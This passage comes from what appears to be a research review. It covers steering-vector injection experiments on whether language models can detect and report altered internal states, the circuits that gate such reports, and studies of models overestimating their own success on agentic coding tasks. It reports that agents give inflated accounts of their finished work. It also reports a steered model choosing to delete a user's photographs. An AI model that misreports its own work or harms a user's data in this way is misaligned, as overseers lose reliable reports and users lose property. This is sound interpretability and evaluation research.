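A model might notice that something is unusual without being able to identify it. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests of 821 concepts, Qwen's detection rate reached 54 per cent at its best layer, counting only coherent answers. It named the right concept no more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75 per cent of its wrong guesses and was also Llama 405B's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sea" for "river".

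Three further experiments with Qwen separate noticing from naming:

- Replacing the model's "Ok." with the name of the concept raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points, but detection by no more than 11.
- Ending the injection before the answer began left detection almost unchanged, while mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in middle and late layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

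Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen first detects that something is wrong and then guesses which concept was injected. If the injection continues during the answer, it makes the concept's name more likely to appear, so some guesses are right.

On this account, noticing an injected concept and naming it should have different error patterns. The vaguer claim, "there is an injected thought", is safer because it depends on the state and could have a margin. The claim "the thought is about rivers" would have no margin, because the model never reads the content. It would still be right more often at higher strengths, because a stronger injection makes the word "river" more likely to appear in the answer. A fall in naming errors as strength increases would therefore not show that the model has access to the content.

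Gemma-3-27B fits this account less well. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked it about injected thoughts, it gave the concept's exact name 31 per cent of the time. With the same injections, it did so only 3 per cent of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection were only pushing the word into the answer, the two rates should have been closer. Of the six models they tested, only Gemma showed this advantage, so the ability may be uncommon.

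### Injected pain

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, applied the method to pain, which matters more than concepts such as dust or apples. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in open models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Adding this direction changed the models' behaviour. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. The model chose to delete the photographs in 80 per cent of trials with the pain direction, 29 per cent with a sadness direction and none without an injection.

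The models hardly ever reported the state. Ferrara measured the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation. By this measure, the original experiments used a dose of about 0.6. In one set of tests, the injection stayed on while the models processed the question and answered it. At this dose, Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 1.9 per cent of reports when it had an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that reduced its trained denial of feelings. The other four versions of the models never named pain.

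When the injection strength was raised to 1.5, Llama-3.1-8B named pain more often, in 37.8 per cent of its reports about itself. But Ferrara also asked it, under the same injection, to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else, and it named pain 38.3 per cent of the time. The injection was affecting everything Llama wrote, including its answers about itself. Without the second test, the higher rate would have looked like evidence that self-reports become reliable once the state is strong enough.

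The models did not report pain accurately at any strength tested. They seem to lack access to the injected state, since their errors did not become rarer with distance in any way that reflected self-knowledge. Weak doses probably don't explain the result, because Gemma did best at a relative strength of 0.2 and the other models in that study at 0.8 to 1.3, and Ferrara's doses of 0.3 to 1.5 cover most of that range. The choice of layer is a more likely explanation, because Ferrara's main tests injected at layer 16 or later, while Llama had compared strengths best in its first six layers. Moving the injection to layer 8 did not make the models report pain, and Ferrara tried earlier layers only by adding the vector at a single token. All of Ferrara's models are also small compared with Claude Opus. The result agrees with Ferrara's earlier finding that eight open models did no better than chance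 at noticing changes to their activations.

In 6 of 20 combinations of model, emotion and injection strength, the models named injected sadness or fear more often when describing themselves than when judging the neutral passage. A model's success at detecting one kind of state is therefore weak evidence that it can detect another, even at the same strength.

### Is it only anomaly detection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting that something is odd rather than that their activations have been altered. To test this, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported an injected thought on these trials. When the researchers added a third option, that the text had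 caused the oddity, neither model could reliably tell an injection from a text-caused oddity.

They also make the more basic argument that every answer a language model gives depends on its activations, even a judgement of whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. On their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the one producing the answer, and correct answers alone cannot show that this second process exists.

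Lindsey accepts that anomaly detection is a possible mechanism, but points out that it would have to be fairly sophisticated, because what counts as normal depends on the prompt. Lindsey also found that models could repeat a sentence accurately while naming a concept injected over the same tokens, which suggests that they keep text and injections somewhat separate. But the models in that experiment were asked which word came to mind, so the injection could have produced the word directly. Lederman and Mahowald do not directly address this objection, but they argue that detecting an anomaly without knowing its content can still be introspection. They compare it to an influential account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which they read as saying that people really can notice that something has happened but invent explanations afterwards.

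A claim about margins does not depend on who is right about the word "introspection". It requires only that the report depend on the state and become more reliable as the state moves away from the boundary, which an anomaly detector can achieve. (The internal components behind detection may settle whether there is a separate monitoring process.)

The objection does affect where the boundary is. If a model's report depends on how unusual its activations are, the relevant distance is measured from the normal range of activations for that prompt, not from zero injection strength. A faint injection would then be harder to notice in contexts where activations already vary a lot. A model could also report an injection when there was none if something else made its activations unusual enough.

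Such errors can be common. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded their prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures of objects, although nothing had been injected. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. Gemma may well have had such an association, but it was wrong to report that the thought had been injected.

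## The circuits that decide whether an injection is reported

A model that denies an injection may have too little internal evidence of one, or it may have enough evidence and still answer no. Only the first is a margin-for-error failure. In that case, the evidence is so close to its normal level that no criterion for answering yes could catch the injection without also producing many false alarms. In the second case, the criterion is too strict, and a different prompt or a small change to the model might fix it. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so researchers have to look inside it or change how readily it says yes to tell them apart.

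### A default "no" that evidence switches off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the components that determine whether Gemma3-27B reports an injection. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials for each. At strength 4, Gemma reported an injection in 38.2 per cent of these trials and gave no false positives.

The researchers broke down each layer's processing into features, which are components that become active for a recognisable kind of text. Two groups of features turned out to matter:

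- Gate features, in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "no". In ordinary text, many of them are active just before the word "no", as in "can't say no". They are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as the concept vector is added or subtracted more strongly.
- Evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to certain directions (one for geological terms responds to "granite"), and together they suppress the gates.

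Gemma therefore answers "no" by default, and an injection weakens that default. Resetting fewer than 200 gates to the values they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Resetting the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" made no real difference. When the researchers copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, Gemma reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them.

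The evidence is spread across many more components than the gating is. Macar and colleagues had to reset about 441,000 evidence carriers to cut detection from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent.

As a simplification, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" at injection strength *α* is

LD(*α*) = *b* − *G*(*α*)

where *G* is the gates' combined push towards "no" and *b* covers everything else. At temperature 0, the model says yes once *G*(*α*) drops below *b*. The evidence is weak if the injection hardly lowers *G*. The criterion is strict if *G* starts far above *b*, so that even a clear drop leaves the answer at "no".

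Some of Gemma's misses seem to come from weak evidence. At the same strength, it detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time, including "garlic" every time, and never detected 63 others, including "silk". The gates stayed more active for concepts that Gemma rarely detected, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). If anything, Gemma detected longer vectors slightly less often.

The direction of an injected vector affected detection more than its length did. Macar and colleagues built artificial vectors along the line from the average undetected concept to the average detected one. The detection rate rose along this line in an S-shaped curve and passed 50 per cent slightly beyond the average detected concept. The margin principle predicts this shape, but the researchers had chosen the line by sorting concepts according to Gemma's reports, so some rise was to be expected.

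### What preference training adds

The base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of control trials and in 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of trials with injections at strengths up to 4. Its d′ is therefore about zero, as expected if the model has no access to the injected state.

The finished model gave no false positives and detected 10.8 per cent of injections at strength 2 and 38.2 per cent at strength 4. Later training had therefore made the answer depend on the injection. If it had only made the criterion stricter, the detection and false-positive rates would have fallen together and d′ would have stayed at zero. The gates also respond much less to injection strength in the base model than in the finished one.

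OLMo-3.1-32B's developers released a copy from each stage of training, so it is possible to see when this change happens. After the stage that trains on example answers, the model's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another, it was 9.8 points above. Macar and colleagues repeated the preference stage with 5,000 pairs of answers and got a gap of 14.4 points. When they randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs, the gap almost vanished. The pairs came from ordinary tasks such as coding and multilingual questions, and the researchers do not know why this training has this effect.

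### Removing the refusal direction

Models trained to refuse harmful requests have a direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed this direction from Gemma. At strength 2, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

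The gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 points, but this doesn't show that Gemma became more sensitive, because relaxing a very strict criterion alone widens the gap. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion in four models' judgements about physical situations with no significant change in sensitivity.

After the removal, Gemma's d′ was 1.81. Its d′ before the removal is uncertain because the false positive rate was too low to measure. With the log-linear correction, the estimate is 1.3 if Gemma gave no false positives in 100 control trials and 2.1 if it gave none in 1,000. If the true rate was 0.12 per cent (about one in 860), the removal left d′ unchanged and shifted only the criterion. The absence of false positives also depends on the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and found that the label "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about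 apples.

The detection rates at two strengths, 10.8 per cent at strength 2 and 38.2 per cent at strength 4, give another estimate. If the average reading grows in proportion to strength, the criterion is about 2.2*σ* above zero. The false positive rate would then be 1.5 per cent, and a hundred control trials would produce no false positives about a fifth of the time. Gemma's d′ at strength 2 would have been only 0.94, so removing the refusal direction would have nearly doubled it.

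On either estimate of d′, most of Gemma's misses at strength 2 came from its criterion. Gemma missed 89 per cent of injections. An unbiased reporter, whose criterion is midway between the average readings with and without an injection, would miss Φ(−d′/2) of them, which is 32 per cent if d′ is 0.94 and 18 per cent if it is 1.81.

Results from further training support the idea that learned denial is involved. Five models were trained to prefer answers that affirm something like internal states over answers that deny them. Detection rose in all five at strength 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Training on emotive language raised false positives sharply, and training on cautious language had no effect.

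### A trained vector and its side effects

Macar and colleagues also used 400 concepts and the correct answers to train a single vector that is added permanently at layer 29. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, again with no false positives. At a fixed false positive rate, a rise of that size adds at least 2.3 to d′, whatever the starting detection rate. However, the false positive rate may have risen unnoticed from an extremely low level, and the vector does contain a general push towards "yes".

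The improvement did not carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge. In one test, Gemma had to say whether it had written an earlier reply or the researchers had inserted it. The vector cut its detection of inserted replies from 36.3 to 16.1 per cent and its false alarms from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent, so d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88. Gemma also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions. On one set, the rate fell from 37.5 to 21.5 per cent. The researchers had trained the vector on short, confident replies, and they think this made Gemma's answers shorter and more assertive in general.

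### Whether something changed, and where

Zou and colleagues used a task that needs no grader. The prompt lists ten tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must name the position or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counts. They tested three models with six sets of position labels.

| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection | Any position, with injection | Any position, without injection | d′ | Criterion score |
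|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 10.6% | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 37.2% | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 76.2% | 12.2% | 1.88 | 0.23 |

For the d′ values here, naming any position counts as reporting an injection. The values are rough because the false positive rates come from only 180 prompts per model. They also average over label sets for which a model's criterion may differ. Without an injection, Llama answered "none" on 97 per cent of prompts when the labels were letters in order, but on only 13 per cent when they were shuffled digits. With ordered letters alone, its d′ is at least 1.7, but this depends on a single false positive in 30 prompts.

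The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model and one or two "router heads" in a later layer. When they reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the models more often answered "none" even though there was an injection. The rate of these wrong answers rose from 38 to 82 per cent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 per cent in Llama and from 24 to 81 per cent in Gemma.

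The router heads mostly determine which position the model names. Zou and colleagues gave the gate heads values from an injection at one position and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the gate heads' position 3 to 5 per cent.

A model can therefore carry information about where an injection happened and still answer "none". When the gate heads were reset but the router heads kept their values from an injected run, the models answered "none" in 54 to 76 per cent of trials.

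The researchers caused these misses themselves, though, and the models' natural misses look different. At the same relative strength, Qwen located well-detected concepts 48.3 per cent of the time and poorly detected ones 1.7 per cent of the time. Across the three models, the main change that the gate heads read was only 1.1 to 1.2 times larger for the well-detected concepts, but the resulting change in the heads' attention towards the right position was 1.8 to 5.3 times larger. These natural misses still look more like weak evidence than a strict criterion, but the evidence is weak mainly because the change was less well aligned with what the heads read, not because it was smaller.

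Zou and colleagues found gates in attention heads, while Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference, since naming one of ten positions requires the model to carry information from that position to the answer. In both studies, a small set of components could block a report even when other parts of the network carried information about the injection.

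### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector for one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking the model whether it had detected an injected thought. Information about the injection could therefore reach the answer only through the results stored while the model processed the earlier text.

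When asked directly, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added to the prompt a document containing the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an argument that language models can access their earlier internal states. These probabilities rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. Meaningless text of the same length had little effect on the answers to this question.

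If we treat these probabilities as rates of yes answers, d′ rose from 0.13 to 2.15, so the document did more than relax the criterion. If it had only relaxed the criterion, d′ would have been 2.15 without the document too, and Qwen would have detected 23 per cent of injections at a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

Evidence of the injection was present inside the model but did not reach its answer. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The difference between runs with and without an injection appeared at about layer 48 of 64 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent under injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

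Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, and later layers reduced it. Injections lowered the same ratio for simple questions whose answer is no, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the rise. But if the ratio starts very low, even a thousandfold increase can leave "no" more likely than "yes".

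Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the late drop but did not test them. Training on human feedback may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the training text, or models may answer no to any unfamiliar question.

The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent and raised its false positive rate to 97 per cent. Those figures imply a detection rate of about 73 per cent and a d′ of about −1.3, so Llama was less likely to report an injection when there was one. Someone who used the document to get more honest reports from an untested model could therefore get false alarms on almost every trial without an injection.

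Qwen also did better with a vaguer question. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", its accuracy was between 68 and 84 per cent, and was highest when the prompt contained the meaningless filler. They point out that a model might answer this question from the injected concept itself, without any sign that it had been injected.

### Separating weak evidence from reluctance

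Comparing each model's misses with those of an unbiased reporter with the same d′ gives a rough estimate of how many of the model's misses come from weak evidence.

| Model and condition | Injections missed | Missed by an unbiased reporter with the same d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | 89% | 18–32% |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2, refusal direction removed | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 60% | 14% |
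| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without the document | 99.7% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, ten positions | 38% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten positions | 25% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-12B, ten positions | 24% | 17% |

The misses in the last column are the margin-for-error failures. Any additional misses come from reluctance to report, which accounts for most of the misses by Gemma3-27B at strength 2 and by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the document. Llama-3.1-8B reports injections more readily than an unbiased reporter would, so weak evidence explains its misses. An unbiased reporter has equal false alarm and miss rates, so a strict criterion may still be better where injections are rare.

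Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without the document fits neither description. Its d′ of 0.13 suggests weak evidence, but its later layers contained a strong signal that the model did not use in its answer. A d′ calculated from answers measures only the evidence that reaches the answer. By that measure, Qwen had almost no access to the injection. A stronger injection would help only if more of the signal got through the last layers.

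These estimates also average over concepts that differ greatly. When Macar and colleagues injected "irony", Gemma never reported it. In one reply, it denied any injected thought and then wrote that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke. The injection had apparently influenced the reply without affecting the denial. An injection can therefore strongly affect behaviour and still be close to the boundary on the measure that the gates respond to.

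Some of the apparent reluctance may be a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing their questions, so that "no" meant the action was a good idea. In 4 of 16 models, a preference for "no" explained most of the apparent caution. It could also explain Gemma's denials, since Gemma's gates are active before "no" in unrelated phrases such as "to no avail". Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of their prompt, but none reversed the question. A reversed version would ask Gemma whether its activations were free of injections, so that "no" would report one. If Gemma became much better at reporting injections when asked this way, its misses would have more to do with the word "no" than with the evidence.

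## Predicting success on tasks near the limit of ability

With injected concepts, the experimenter chooses how far each case is from the boundary. The limit of a model's ability is harder to locate, because the only way to check a forecast such as "I can fix this bug" is to let the model try. Such forecasts matter most for agents, models that complete tasks in many steps by running commands and editing files, because a bad forecast can waste hours of work.

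### Success curves

The usual picture of a model's limit comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded how long human experts needed for a range of software and reasoning tasks. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of succeeding at a task, *t* is the time an expert needs for that task, and *α* and *β* are fitted parameters. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

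Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so success is uncertain over a wide range of task lengths. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the best models of late 2025 succeeded half of the time on tasks of about two hours and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 40 minutes. By METR's formula, success would then drop to 20 per cent at about six hours. METR (2026) warns that this formula tends to give too shallow a slope, so the true range may be narrower.

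A single failure on a task near the limit of a model's ability does not show that the forecast was wrong. If a model accurately gives itself an 80 per cent chance on each of ten independent tasks, it still has an 89 per cent chance of failing at least one. Averages over many tasks are much stronger evidence. If forecasts for 100 independent tasks are accurate and average 77 per cent, the model should almost always succeed on between 65 and 89 of them.

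The Brier score for individual forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of success, *p*, scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 0.25 for a task with even odds and 0.09 for one with a 90 per cent chance of success. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* calls this unavoidable error the noise floor and calculates it for success rates based on ten attempts, where it is a tenth as large.

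AUROC has a ceiling too, which depends on how success rates vary across tasks. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and each task is attempted once, a forecaster who knows every task's success rate gets an AUROC of 0.83. The maximum falls to 0.5 if every task has even odds.

Like average accuracy, the height of the curve does not show how uncertain each task is. At the length where a model solves half of the tasks, it might have a 50 per cent chance on each one, or it might always solve half and never solve the rest. If it attempted each task twice, it would succeed both times on a quarter of the tasks in the first case and on half in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent expected from independent runs. Many tasks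 that look uncertain from the curve therefore seem to be ones that a given model consistently solves or consistently fails. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) allows for this by giving each task its own latent difficulty, which need not match the time humans take to complete it.

### Forecasts before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers switched off written reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the task before forecasting.

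Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. Most still tended to give higher forecasts for the tasks they solved than for those they failed, with an AUROC above 0.5. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose, and their AUROC also seemed to improve.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined the contract, and learned the result of any program it submitted. It could solve half of the tasks, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could solve.

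The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. In almost every case, a model accepted a contract if its stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined otherwise. The models were somewhat averse to risk, but they still accepted too many contracts because their forecasts were too high. However, each model wrote its forecast and its decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the written forecast. The result does not show that the same estimate guides a model's decisions when it isn't asked for a forecast.

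Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at recognising which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 changed little, and its profit stayed near zero.

A model can raise its profits considerably just by being more cautious. If *H* is the share of solvable tasks that it accepts and *F* is the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is (*H* − *F*)/2 dollars. With a d′ of 1, it earns 19 cents per contract if its criterion is unbiased and 7 cents if its criterion is 1.5*σ* too low.

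The choice of tasks makes this experiment a good test of whether prediction errors cluster near the limit of ability. Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They left out the other 59 per cent, which probably included most of the borderline tasks. If errors clustered near the limit, the models should have made few on the tasks that remained, but every model stayed overconfident, and GPT-4.1 earned almost nothing.

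Some of the 193 failures may have come from faulty tests or unclear instructions, which a model could not be expected to foresee. But unless these problems explain most of the failures, models were overclaiming well beyond the borderline cases.

### Forecasts during and after the work

As an agent works on a task, its chance of success should move towards 0 or 100 per cent. A finished program, for example, either passes the tests or fails them. If distance from even odds made forecasts reliable, they should improve as the work goes on.

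Barkan and colleagues tested how well models predict their own success on 499 tasks that required fixing problems in existing software. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls (single commands or pieces of code) and restated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures at the end than after the first call. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

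The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so the difference was largest early on. Later, their confidence on the failed tasks caught up.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast and could read the files but not run any code. The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

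| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Reviewing the finished program | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Reviewing it with instructions to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

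After reviewing the finished programs, Gemini predicted 77 per cent success, but the true figure was 22 per cent. Its forecasts before the attempt were even further off, at close to 100 per cent for nearly every task. In all three models, these earlier forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically reliable.

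Claude's confidence fell during the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues found the opposite for the Sonnet models. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues asked the copy to look for signs of confusion in another agent's unfinished work. Confidence fell about as much for successful attempts as for failed ones. Claude went from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at telling which attempts would fail.

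Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to find bugs also mainly shifted its criterion. Its estimates of success fell by 11 points on programs that worked and 12 points on programs that did not. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates gave better-calibrated results than asking it to find bugs did. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on programs that failed than on programs that worked, which would mean a gain in sensitivity, but chance could explain those differences.

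The forecasts erred mostly towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 per cent or higher, but only 11 per cent of forecasts for successful tasks put it below 30 per cent. This could reflect a boundary shifted towards overclaiming, or a model that gives high numbers whatever the task, as Gemini nearly did when forecasting before each attempt. The study compared each forecast with a single attempt, so its results don't show which tasks were borderline.

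### Thirty-two attempts at each task

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested the large open model GLM-5.2 and two models with 9 billion parameters on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Each model read a task description and estimated its chance of success five times. The researchers compared the average estimate with the model's results over up to 32 attempts.

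| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The models lowered their forecasts by roughly the right amount on the harder benchmark. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 points lower there than on the easier one, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. But the forecasts started too high, which looks more like a misjudgment of where the models' ability ends than a lack of access to information about that ability.

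The models' forecasts did less well on individual tasks. On the easier benchmark, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Forecasting each model's own average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its forecasts lowers the Brier score by the square of that overconfidence, to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. Overconfidence therefore explains nearly all of the gap between the forecasts and the constant, but the corrected forecasts would be little or no better than the constant. They may still put tasks in a useful order, because forecasts that do so can score poorly if they are spread too widely.

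Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88 per cent chance on one task and then failed all 32 attempts. Its true success rate was probably below 9 per cent, at least 41 points from even odds, so large errors can occur far from that boundary. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88 per cent for that task and succeeded 26 times. The identical forecasts suggest that both models were judging how hard the description looked rather than what they could do. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18 per cent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96 per cent and succeeded 29 times. The researchers chose both tasks as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

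Suvarna and colleagues collected a forecast and a measured success rate for each task, which is all an error-distance curve requires. But apart from these two examples, they report only averages for each benchmark. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues break forecasts down by each task's success rate.

### Errors at different levels of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives results by difficulty, though for a different kind of task. The researchers told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probability from official life tables, so their measure of distance did not depend on luck.

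On the hardest version, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. On the easiest version, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy.

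Some of this effect is reasonable. A forecaster with a noisy reading of difficulty should keep its forecasts closer to the average than the true probabilities are, which makes them too high for hard tasks and too low for easy ones, but it should not be overconfident on average. GLM-5.2 was overconfident even on a benchmark where it succeeded 73 per cent of the time, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

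The errors cluster near the boundary between likely success and likely failure if we read the forecasts as yes-or-no claims, but not if we read them as numbers. If we interpolate linearly between the averages for the hardest and easiest versions, stated confidence passes 50 per cent when the true probability of success is about 38 per cent. The forecasts would therefore give the wrong answer to "is success more likely than failure?" only when the true probability is between 38 and 50 per cent, a modest displacement of the boundary. The numerical errors are largest on the hardest tasks, far from the boundary. However, the models could see the required precision in the question, so they needed little knowledge of their own abilities to judge how hard the task was.

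Two other studies also found inaccurate self-assessments away from the limit of ability. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. The gap rose from −2.5 to 19.6 percentage points for the Claude model and from 10.8 to 37.2 for the GPT model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest problems, but on the rest, their difficulty ratings barely correlated with their success.

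These results fit a displaced boundary better than errors clustered around the true boundary. But displacement alone does not explain why forecasts are high for tasks that a model almost never completes, or why they only weakly separate successes from failures. An AUROC of 0.64, among the best in Kaddour and colleagues' results, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 if the readings are normally distributed. With that much noise, few tasks are far from the boundary in units of *σ*, even if the model always solves some and always fails others.

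### Models from late 2026

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some evidence about newer models, though not about forecasts of success. In a preliminary study, models rebuilt programs from scratch and then estimated their own scores from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by an average of 20 points. In a later run, GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points.

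Opus 5 averaged 96.8 per cent on these tasks, which left it almost no room to overestimate, so it may not have had better self-knowledge. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often gave themselves about 80 regardless of their real scores, and Opus 5 gave itself 86 for two nearly perfect programs. A model that always gives itself a score in the eighties will look overconfident when it does badly and underconfident when it does well. On one program, Sol and Opus 5 both estimated about 70 per cent but scored 7 and 14.5 per cent.

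The newest models were better at forecasting how long tasks would take them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated their running times for 222 tasks, from single questions to research projects. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable typically forecast that it would take about eight times as long, and Astra about thirteen times. Sol's forecasts were also about three times too long on average. This again shows good sensitivity with a steady bias, but the differences in task length were large and often obvious from the description.

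Testing forecasts of success at the limit of these models' abilities would require enough tasks that they only sometimes complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Researchers may therefore struggle to find the limit of the strongest models' abilities, let alone measure how far a task is from it.

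## Where trained abstention goes wrong

Several training methods try to teach models to recognize when they are likely to fail and to decline to answer. Researchers often judge these methods by how many mistakes they prevent, but the harm from a wrong decision about whether to answer depends on how far the question is from the point where answering stops being worth the risk.

### What a wrong decision costs

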